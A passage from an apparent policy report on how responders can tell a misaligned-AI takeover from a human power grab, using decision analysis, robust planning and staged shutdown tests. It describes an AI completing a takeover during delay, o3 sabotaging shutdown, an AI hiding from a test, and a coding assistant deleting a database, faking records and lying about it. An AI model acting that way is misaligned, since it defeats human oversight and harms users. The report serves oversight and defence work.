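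A plotter could forge evidence in the opposite direction by planting traces of a rogue AI. Suppose this raises the share of power grabs that produce an "AI" result from 20% to 60%. Unsuspecting responders who follow the policy in the middle row would then have an expected loss of 41.6, again slightly worse than with no test.

### When holding is the wrong choice

Holding is only 2 points better than a shutdown in the original example, so a small change can reverse the choice. The most important change to consider is the chance that a misaligned AI completes its takeover while the responders hold. A completed takeover would raise the loss from 40 to 100, so even a 7% chance of it gives a shutdown the lower expected loss.

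The larger that chance is, the less sure responders need to be about the cause before they act:

| Chance that a misaligned AI completes its takeover during holding | Loss from holding if misaligned AI is the cause | When a shutdown is the best response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Above a 55% chance of misaligned AI |
| 10% | 46 | Above 48% |
| 25% | 55 | Above 41% |
| 40% | 64 | Above 37% |

In the last row, holding is never the best response, even when the evidence is weak. If the chance of misaligned AI is below 37%, the responders would do better to act against people, again assuming that a power grab is one and a half times as likely as a structural cause.

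Under minimax regret, the responders would instead keep holding until the chance of a completed takeover exceeded 58%, because only then would the largest regret from holding exceed the 55 from a shutdown. If delay could make the takeover irreversible, this high threshold is a strong reason not to rely on minimax regret alone.

If responders think a score of 100 is too low for permanently losing human control and raise it to 1,000, they also have to rescale the other losses. With only that score raised, a chance of less than 0.5% that the AI would finish its takeover during holding would justify a shutdown. But a mistaken shutdown might give a minister enough time to make his own rule permanent, and that would also score 1,000.

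Holding is also the worse choice if trying a remedy would do little harm. Suppose the agency can pause its AI for two days and pay pensions by hand, so that a mistaken shutdown loses 45 instead of 70 or 60. If the pause works as well against a misaligned AI as the full shutdown, its expected loss falls to 32.5, compared with 41 for holding. Responders should therefore look for smaller, reversible versions of a remedy before they spend days arguing about whether the full version is justified.

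### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

Suppose a misaligned AI would have an even chance of completing its takeover while the responders hold. The loss from holding if misaligned AI is the cause then rises to 70, and the largest regret from holding rises to 50. Under minimax regret, the responders would still hold, because the largest regret from a shutdown is 55.

A general then proposes cutting off the internet worldwide. He estimates a loss of 10 if a misaligned AI is responsible and 95 otherwise. Minimax regret rules out this plan because its largest regret is 80. But adding it to the options lowers the best possible loss against a misaligned AI from 20 to 10, which raises the largest regret of holding to 60. The largest regret of a shutdown stays at 55, so the proposal changes the responders' decision to shutting down the AI systems, even though they reject the general's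 plan.

Economists have known about this weakness for decades. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which develops a version of minimax regret for people who receive evidence in stages, describes it as well known. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for a contract could exploit it. A faction in a takeover could do the same, though not with the original figures, because holding never loses more than 45 and every other response has a largest regret of at least 55.

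Anderson and Zachary also prove that if a rule uses only regrets, and an unchosen option can never affect it, then under some mild conditions it amounts to minimising expected loss with some set of probabilities. Responders must therefore either accept probabilities or guard against manipulation. They could guard against manipulation by agreeing on the list of options before anyone calculates the losses, and leaving out plans that nobody would authorise.

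### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding options that do acceptably well across many possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000 for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain in *Tough enough?*, analysts build a computer model and run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for the conditions under which each option fails, use what they find to design better options, and run the model again.

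The analysts usually reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leave the choice to the officials. In a takeover, they could vary their assumptions about the probability of each cause, the speed of copying, the loyalty of the police and the number of people who depend on AI. The responders might learn, for example, that holding works unless an AI can double its copies in less than a day, and then focus on finding out whether it can.

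Researchers often recommend choosing an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. Which option that is depends on what counts as good enough. If the pensions agency's responders can accept a loss of up to 45, holding is acceptable under all three causes, while each remedy is acceptable only under the cause it is meant for. If they can accept no more than 30, holding is unacceptable under every cause.

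Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper objection. To say that an option works in "most" futures, someone has to decide how much each future counts. This looks very much like giving each one a probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. They suggest the objection may be answerable. In the meantime, responders should be careful with claims about the percentage of futures in which an option works, because an analyst could make the option look more robust by adding many similar futures that favor it.

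### A real application on the Colorado River

The US government recently used this approach to plan the operation of Lake Powell and Lake Mead, two reservoirs on the Colorado River. The river supplies about 40 million people and has been in drought since 2000. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) tests several plans in 400 possible futures without assigning probabilities to those futures. The agency first adopted such methods in a 2012 study with RAND. It says its earlier probabilistic projections failed to convey the real risks and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought.

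One test was whether Lake Powell would stay above 3,500 feet throughout 2027 to 2039. That is ten feet above the level at which its dam can no longer generate electricity. With no new action, the lake met this standard in 4% of futures. It did so in 58% under the agency's preferred plan and 94% under the most protective plan.

The agency passed over the most protective plan because keeping more water in the reservoirs leaves less for farms and cities. That plan could cut deliveries downstream by up to 4 million acre-feet a year, and the preferred plan by up to 3.6 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The preferred plan also had smaller average cuts than the other plans that protected the reservoirs about as well in conditions like the driest decade on record.

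The analysis also found that the preferred plan would probably fail to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,500 feet if the river's natural flow averaged 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less over the next decade. The average in the driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, was 11.8 million. Officials can't say how likely such a low average is, but they can measure the river's flow and see whether it is approaching that level.

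In August 2026, the US government adopted a ten-year framework for the Colorado River that sets operating rules for only about two years at a time, according to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The seven states that share the river had failed to agree on a longer plan. It is too early to know how well the framework will work.

The case shows that a government can make a major decision without agreed probabilities. But the agency had a century of river data and spent more than four years consulting people. Responders to a takeover would have to do most of the modelling before the crisis. Unlike a river, an opponent could study the plan and adapt to each response, so the modelling would have to include futures in which that happens.

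### Agreeing on thresholds before a crisis

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues for using robust decision making to prepare for AI crises. It proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for various scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation will do and what resources it will commit. Organisations might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

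Agreeing on thresholds in advance makes it harder for people to adjust the standard of proof to suit themselves. During a crisis, a minister might demand 95% certainty before anyone investigates him, but only 30% before engineers switch off parliament's AI. If he had signed a plan that set these thresholds at 56% and 55% respectively, other institutions could hold him to it. They would also need to estimate the probabilities themselves, since he could otherwise claim that the evidence fell just short of the threshold.

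Setting the threshold too low or too high can do harm. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. The right threshold can change during a crisis. The 55% threshold for a shutdown would be too high if responders discovered that an AI had a 25% chance of completing its takeover while they waited. A plan should therefore include the estimated losses used to set each threshold, so that responders can change one figure and recalculate within minutes.

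An opponent who knew the threshold could try to keep the evidence just below it. Mengesha would allow the authority running the registry to publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans. That would keep the plans from most outsiders, but not from a plotter who worked for one of the organisations that filed them.

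## Testing the diagnosis and changing course

A threshold for committing to a remedy helps only if responders keep updating the probabilities they compare against it. Many will stop updating too soon, because once they have an explanation that fits, they have less reason to look for another.

### Settling on a cause too early

Doctors call it premature closure when someone accepts a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. In a 2005 study of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon found that premature closure was the most common single cause. But they already knew that the diagnoses were wrong, and in a 2017 experiment by Laura Zwaan and colleagues, doctors found about twice as many biases in a case history when its ending implied a mistaken diagnosis. The 2005 study also had no comparison group of doctors who settled on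 a diagnosis early and were right.

In a 2015 randomised trial, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues had 297 British family doctors diagnose simulated patients. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses at the start were right about 69% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no list. Doctors who saw the list only after gathering information did hardly any better than those without one. The gain from the early list was small, but it suggests that responders should list the possible causes in the first hour of a crisis.

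American officials came close to a serious misjudgment in February 1998, when intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified military computer systems. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). At the time, the US was sending about 2,000 marines to the Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. In an internal memo, *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), the FBI told field offices that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department.

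After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager guiding them. The link to Emirnet had been weak evidence because hackers often hide their location by going through other people's machines. The intrusions also involved systems at Harvard, and nobody would have taken that as evidence that Harvard was attacking the Pentagon.

The National Security Archive mentions no plan to retaliate for the hacking. But the US was already considering strikes on Iraq, and an apparent Iraqi cyberattack could have strengthened the case for them. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, reached a deal with Iraq on 23 February, two days before FBI agents searched the Californians' homes. If the dispute had reached a crisis a week earlier without a deal, the president might have had to decide whether to strike while his advisers still suspected Iraq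 of the hacking.

### Hesitating when the attacker is an AI

Responders may also react differently to an AI suspect than to a human one. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports a simulation experiment with national security professionals from across the United States. The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte works, describes a sample of almost 700 that includes professionals from Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, so the journal article may cover only some of them.

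All the participants faced a foreign government interfering in an election. In one version, the hackers were human. In another, AI assisted them, and in the last, a "strategic" AI program ran the whole operation. Participants facing the strategic AI were more hesitant, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. Those in the other two groups mostly acted as they had been trained to.

A small group who believed AI could eventually replace their profession completely reacted in the opposite way, taking risks and ignoring their training when they faced the strategic AI. According to the VCU Wilder School, experience and education moderated people's reactions to AI-assisted hackers but not to the strategic AI. The published summaries give only the direction of these effects, so they don't indicate how many hours of delay such hesitation might cause.

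Whyte later ran two more simulations with military and policy professionals, this time giving their own side AI as a tool. The VCU Wilder School reports that participants again hesitated when the AI had authority to make decisions, but behaved much as usual when it only assisted them. By contrast, in crisis games that the American think tank CSIS describes in *Algorithmic Stability*, a rival power's level of AI had no observable effect on experienced players' strategy. The rival in those games was still a state, which may explain the difference.

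Whyte told participants who was attacking them, so his experiment doesn't show how well people diagnose a cause. It does suggest that calling the suspect an AI could slow a team down, while calling it a person could make the team too comfortable with its usual methods. A team leader could avoid some of this by ordering the holding measures before anyone discusses suspects.

### Writing down what each cause predicts

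The responders at the pensions agency could now write the possible causes on one page: misaligned AI, a human power grab, a structural loss of control, a mixture of these, and a cause nobody has thought of. The last entry matters because Edwards listed four explanations for the RubyGems attack, and none was right.

Before each new measure, the team should write down what results it would expect under each possible cause. If it would expect the same results under every cause, the measure may still limit the damage, but it won't help with the diagnosis. The team should also record which result would change its mind, because people who have already seen the result can usually fit it to their favourite theory.

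A separate team then argues against the leading explanation. It needs its own access to the evidence, since people who see only the first team's summary will probably repeat its mistakes. It should also include people who really doubt the explanation. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a genuine dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone told to play devil's advocate.

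Finally, the responders set review times in advance, perhaps 24 hours after each measure and at least once a week. The person who chose the current remedy shouldn't be able to cancel a review, and nobody should have to claim that the remedy is failing in order to get one.

### Using a partial shutdown as a test

Suppose the agency pauses 200 of its 400 AI agents for a day, after copying their memory. Engineers choose the agents by lot, so that the paused and running agents are comparable and no one can predict which will stop. The responders start with the earlier probabilities of 50% for misaligned AI, 30% for a power grab and 20% for a structural cause, again leaving out combinations of causes. They then estimate how likely each reaction to the pause is under each cause. The figures are invented.

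| Main reaction within a day | If misaligned AI | If human power grab | If structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agents try to restart the paused ones without orders | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| A senior official demands particular agents back and won't say what they do | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Staff complain about the backlog, and nothing else happens | 35% | 30% | 70% |

The responders use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each cause. They multiply its old probability by the chance of the reaction they saw if that cause were the true one, then divide by the sum of these products for all the causes. If the running agents try to restart the others, the products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for misaligned AI, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for a power grab and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for a structural cause. They add up to 0.29, so the probability of misaligned AI rises from 50% to 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or about 86%.

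The last column uses the losses from the earlier decision example.

| Reaction | Misaligned AI | Human power grab | Structural | Response with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents try to restart the others | 86% | 10% | 3% | Shutting down AI systems |
| An official demands agents back | 25% | 59% | 16% | Acting against people |
| Only complaints | 43% | 22% | 35% | Holding |

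The 86% estimate assumes that agents rarely resist a pause for innocent reasons, but they may do so more often. The Institute for Security and Technology cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish its task. If agents tried to restart one another in 25% of power grabs and 30% of structural cases, seeing them do so would raise the chance of misaligned AI to only 65%. A shutdown would still be the best response, but by a much smaller margin.

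A misaligned AI might also recognise the test and wait. Suppose it would try to restart the other agents only 10% of the time and stay quiet 75% of the time. A day with nothing but complaints would then raise the chance of misaligned AI to 62%, because a power grab would more often have led an official to make a demand. The best response to that day would change from holding to shutting down.

This is why the responders need to write down their estimates before they see the result. Otherwise, if the AI stays quiet, someone who wants a shutdown can say that it must be waiting, and someone who opposes a shutdown can say that the silence clears it. An adviser who thinks both resistance and silence point to misaligned AI should have to name a result that would point away from it, which in this case is the official's demand.

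### How well structured methods work

Intelligence agencies have taught a similar procedure for decades. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

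Tests of the method have had mixed results. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues gave people evidence about the explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The method reduced participants' tendency to favour evidence for their initial view, but only among those without professional experience of analysis.

In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 working intelligence analysts. Those trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. In a related study, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts using the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method.

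The same study got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then averaging them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Responders can do this in a few minutes if each person writes down estimates before hearing anyone else's. Averaging is less useful if everyone has read the same forged log.

These were written exercises with known answers, so they can't show how any method performs in a crisis against an opponent who reacts. The pensions agency's procedure also differs from Heuer's in that it uses probabilities and creates new evidence by changing something. Those differences may make it work better, but nobody has tested it in a takeover exercise. Its most dependable benefit is probably a dated record of what the responders believed and why.

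### What warning indicators can separate

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed seven indicators of AI loss of control. All seven describe how an AI system behaves, so most of them also fit a system that someone has ordered to behave that way.

| Indicator | What could produce it besides accidental misalignment | What would help to separate the causes |
|---|---|---|
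| Scheming | Someone built in a secret loyalty | Whom the hidden goal benefits |
| Manipulation | A plotter ordered it | Whether the targets matter to one faction |
| Deception | A plotter wanted a cover story | Original instructions, from a copy outside the plotter's reach |
| Self-preservation | A plotter ordered backups, or the system wants to finish a task | Whether it still resists when told that shutdown takes priority |
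| Unauthorised resource acquisition | A manager approved it informally | Purchase and permission records |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal in training) | Few plots would explain it | Behavior in a situation that training didn't cover |
| Model and behavior drift | A developer's update, or feedback from users who reward agreeable answers | Records of who changed the model, and when |

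Goal misgeneralization best distinguishes misaligned AI from a power grab, because a plotter would want the system to pursue his goal correctly. Drift caused by user feedback comes closest to a structural cause, but the evidence for it is thin. The institute relies on a 2023 Stanford and Berkeley study that compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. The study showed that a model's behavior can change between versions, but not that models become less safe with use.

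An AI system can deceive people without being part of a plot or planning to escape. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely said the data could not be restored. In a ministry, the same behavior could look like a faction destroying evidence.

The institute's warning levels, from 0 to 5, measure how widespread and harmful the behavior is, not what caused it. Level 1 means researchers have seen an indicator only in tests, while level 3 can mean repeated incidents across deployments. If a minister's drones obeyed him perfectly during a coup, they might show none of the indicators and remain at level 0. A tax office that no longer checked its AI's decisions could also be at level 0.

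Responders can still use the scale to decide when to act, but they shouldn't treat a high score as evidence against human involvement, or a low score as a sign that no takeover is under way. The institute warns that by level 4, the systems may already be widely deployed.

### Switching to a different remedy

Suppose the police in the logistics case discover that payments for servers continued from the supplier's account while the finance manager was in custody without a phone, and further tests point to the company's agents. The police would normally drop the case against her, return the seized servers and unfreeze the account, which would give the agents back both the servers and the account.

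They should therefore maintain the containment while they change its target. The seizure order probably rests on the suspicion of fraud, so lawyers need a new legal basis for holding the servers before the old one lapses. Engineers can then look for other copies and restrict the agents' permissions. These measures don't justify keeping the manager in custody, and the police should release her once they have no grounds to hold her.

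If responders switch from blaming an AI to suspecting a minister, they also have to change who controls containment. Hospitals could get their AI back while the minister's agents stay shut down. Passwords, backup copies and the right to grant exemptions would move to an institution he doesn't run.

Officials should correct a false accusation as prominently as they made it, and tell the accused person first. Simply withdrawing the accusation may not be enough. In experiments published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire that included a suspected cause and, later, a correction withdrawing it. Many readers still used the withdrawn cause to explain the fire, but they did so less when they were given another explanation. Officials can offer another explanation if the evidence supports it. If it doesn't, they should say that the cause is unknown,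 because a guess could lead to a second false accusation.

Compensation can take years. In August 2002 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest" in the investigation of anthrax letters that had killed five people. Prosecutors never charged him, and in June 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. A crisis plan could include a fund that pays for lost wages and legal costs within weeks and leaves larger claims to the courts. The fund should also cover companies whose systems responders shut down by mistake.

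Responders can restore AI systems in stages and treat each stage as another test. The pensions agency might bring back 40 agents for two days with permission only to read files, then let them prepare payments for a person to approve, and then add the other 360 in groups. If strange requests reappear when one group returns, engineers can examine that group first. Responders should keep the old logs and the manual service until the last group has run normally for a while, since the new diagnosis could also be wrong.

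### Why officials resist reversing themselves

Officials who change course have to admit that they harmed someone for no good reason, and they may face lawsuits or lose their jobs. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide research money between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier chosen a part that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the bad choice from someone else gave it about $9 million. The money was imaginary, but real officials have much more to lose by admitting a mistake.

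The Navy's response to the Iowa explosion shows how slow a reversal can be. Its first investigation concluded that Clayton Hartwig, a sailor who died in the blast, had probably caused it deliberately. In May 1990 tests at Sandia National Laboratories showed that pushing the gunpowder bags into the gun too fast could set them off. The Navy suspended firing of these guns and reopened the inquiry at once, but it did not withdraw the accusation and apologise to Hartwig's family until October 1991.

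Putting new people in charge of an investigation can help because they are more willing to drop an old theory, but they still need someone to challenge the theory they adopt instead. The FBI changed the leadership of the anthrax investigation in 2006, and the new leaders turned from Hatfill to another scientist, Bruce Ivins. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before any trial. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

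Commitments made before a crisis can make reversing course feel less like a personal failure. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing course of action if they had set a minimum target beforehand, or if they expected to be judged on how they decided rather than on the result. A government could promise not to punish officials for honest mistakes if they recorded the evidence and held reviews on time. Its first public statement could call the diagnosis provisional and give the date of the next review, so that a change would look planned.

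The plan should also set how far the evidence must move before responders reverse a decision, or they may switch back and forth with every new report. In the earlier example, a shutdown became better than holding once the chance of misaligned AI rose above 55%. If undoing the shutdown adds 5 points of damage through confusion and restart work, returning to holding is worthwhile only once that chance falls below about 43%. Between 43% and 55%, responders would keep the shutdown in place and continue testing. People in custody need a separate rule, because the disruption of changing course doesn't justify detaining someone the police no longer have grounds to suspect.
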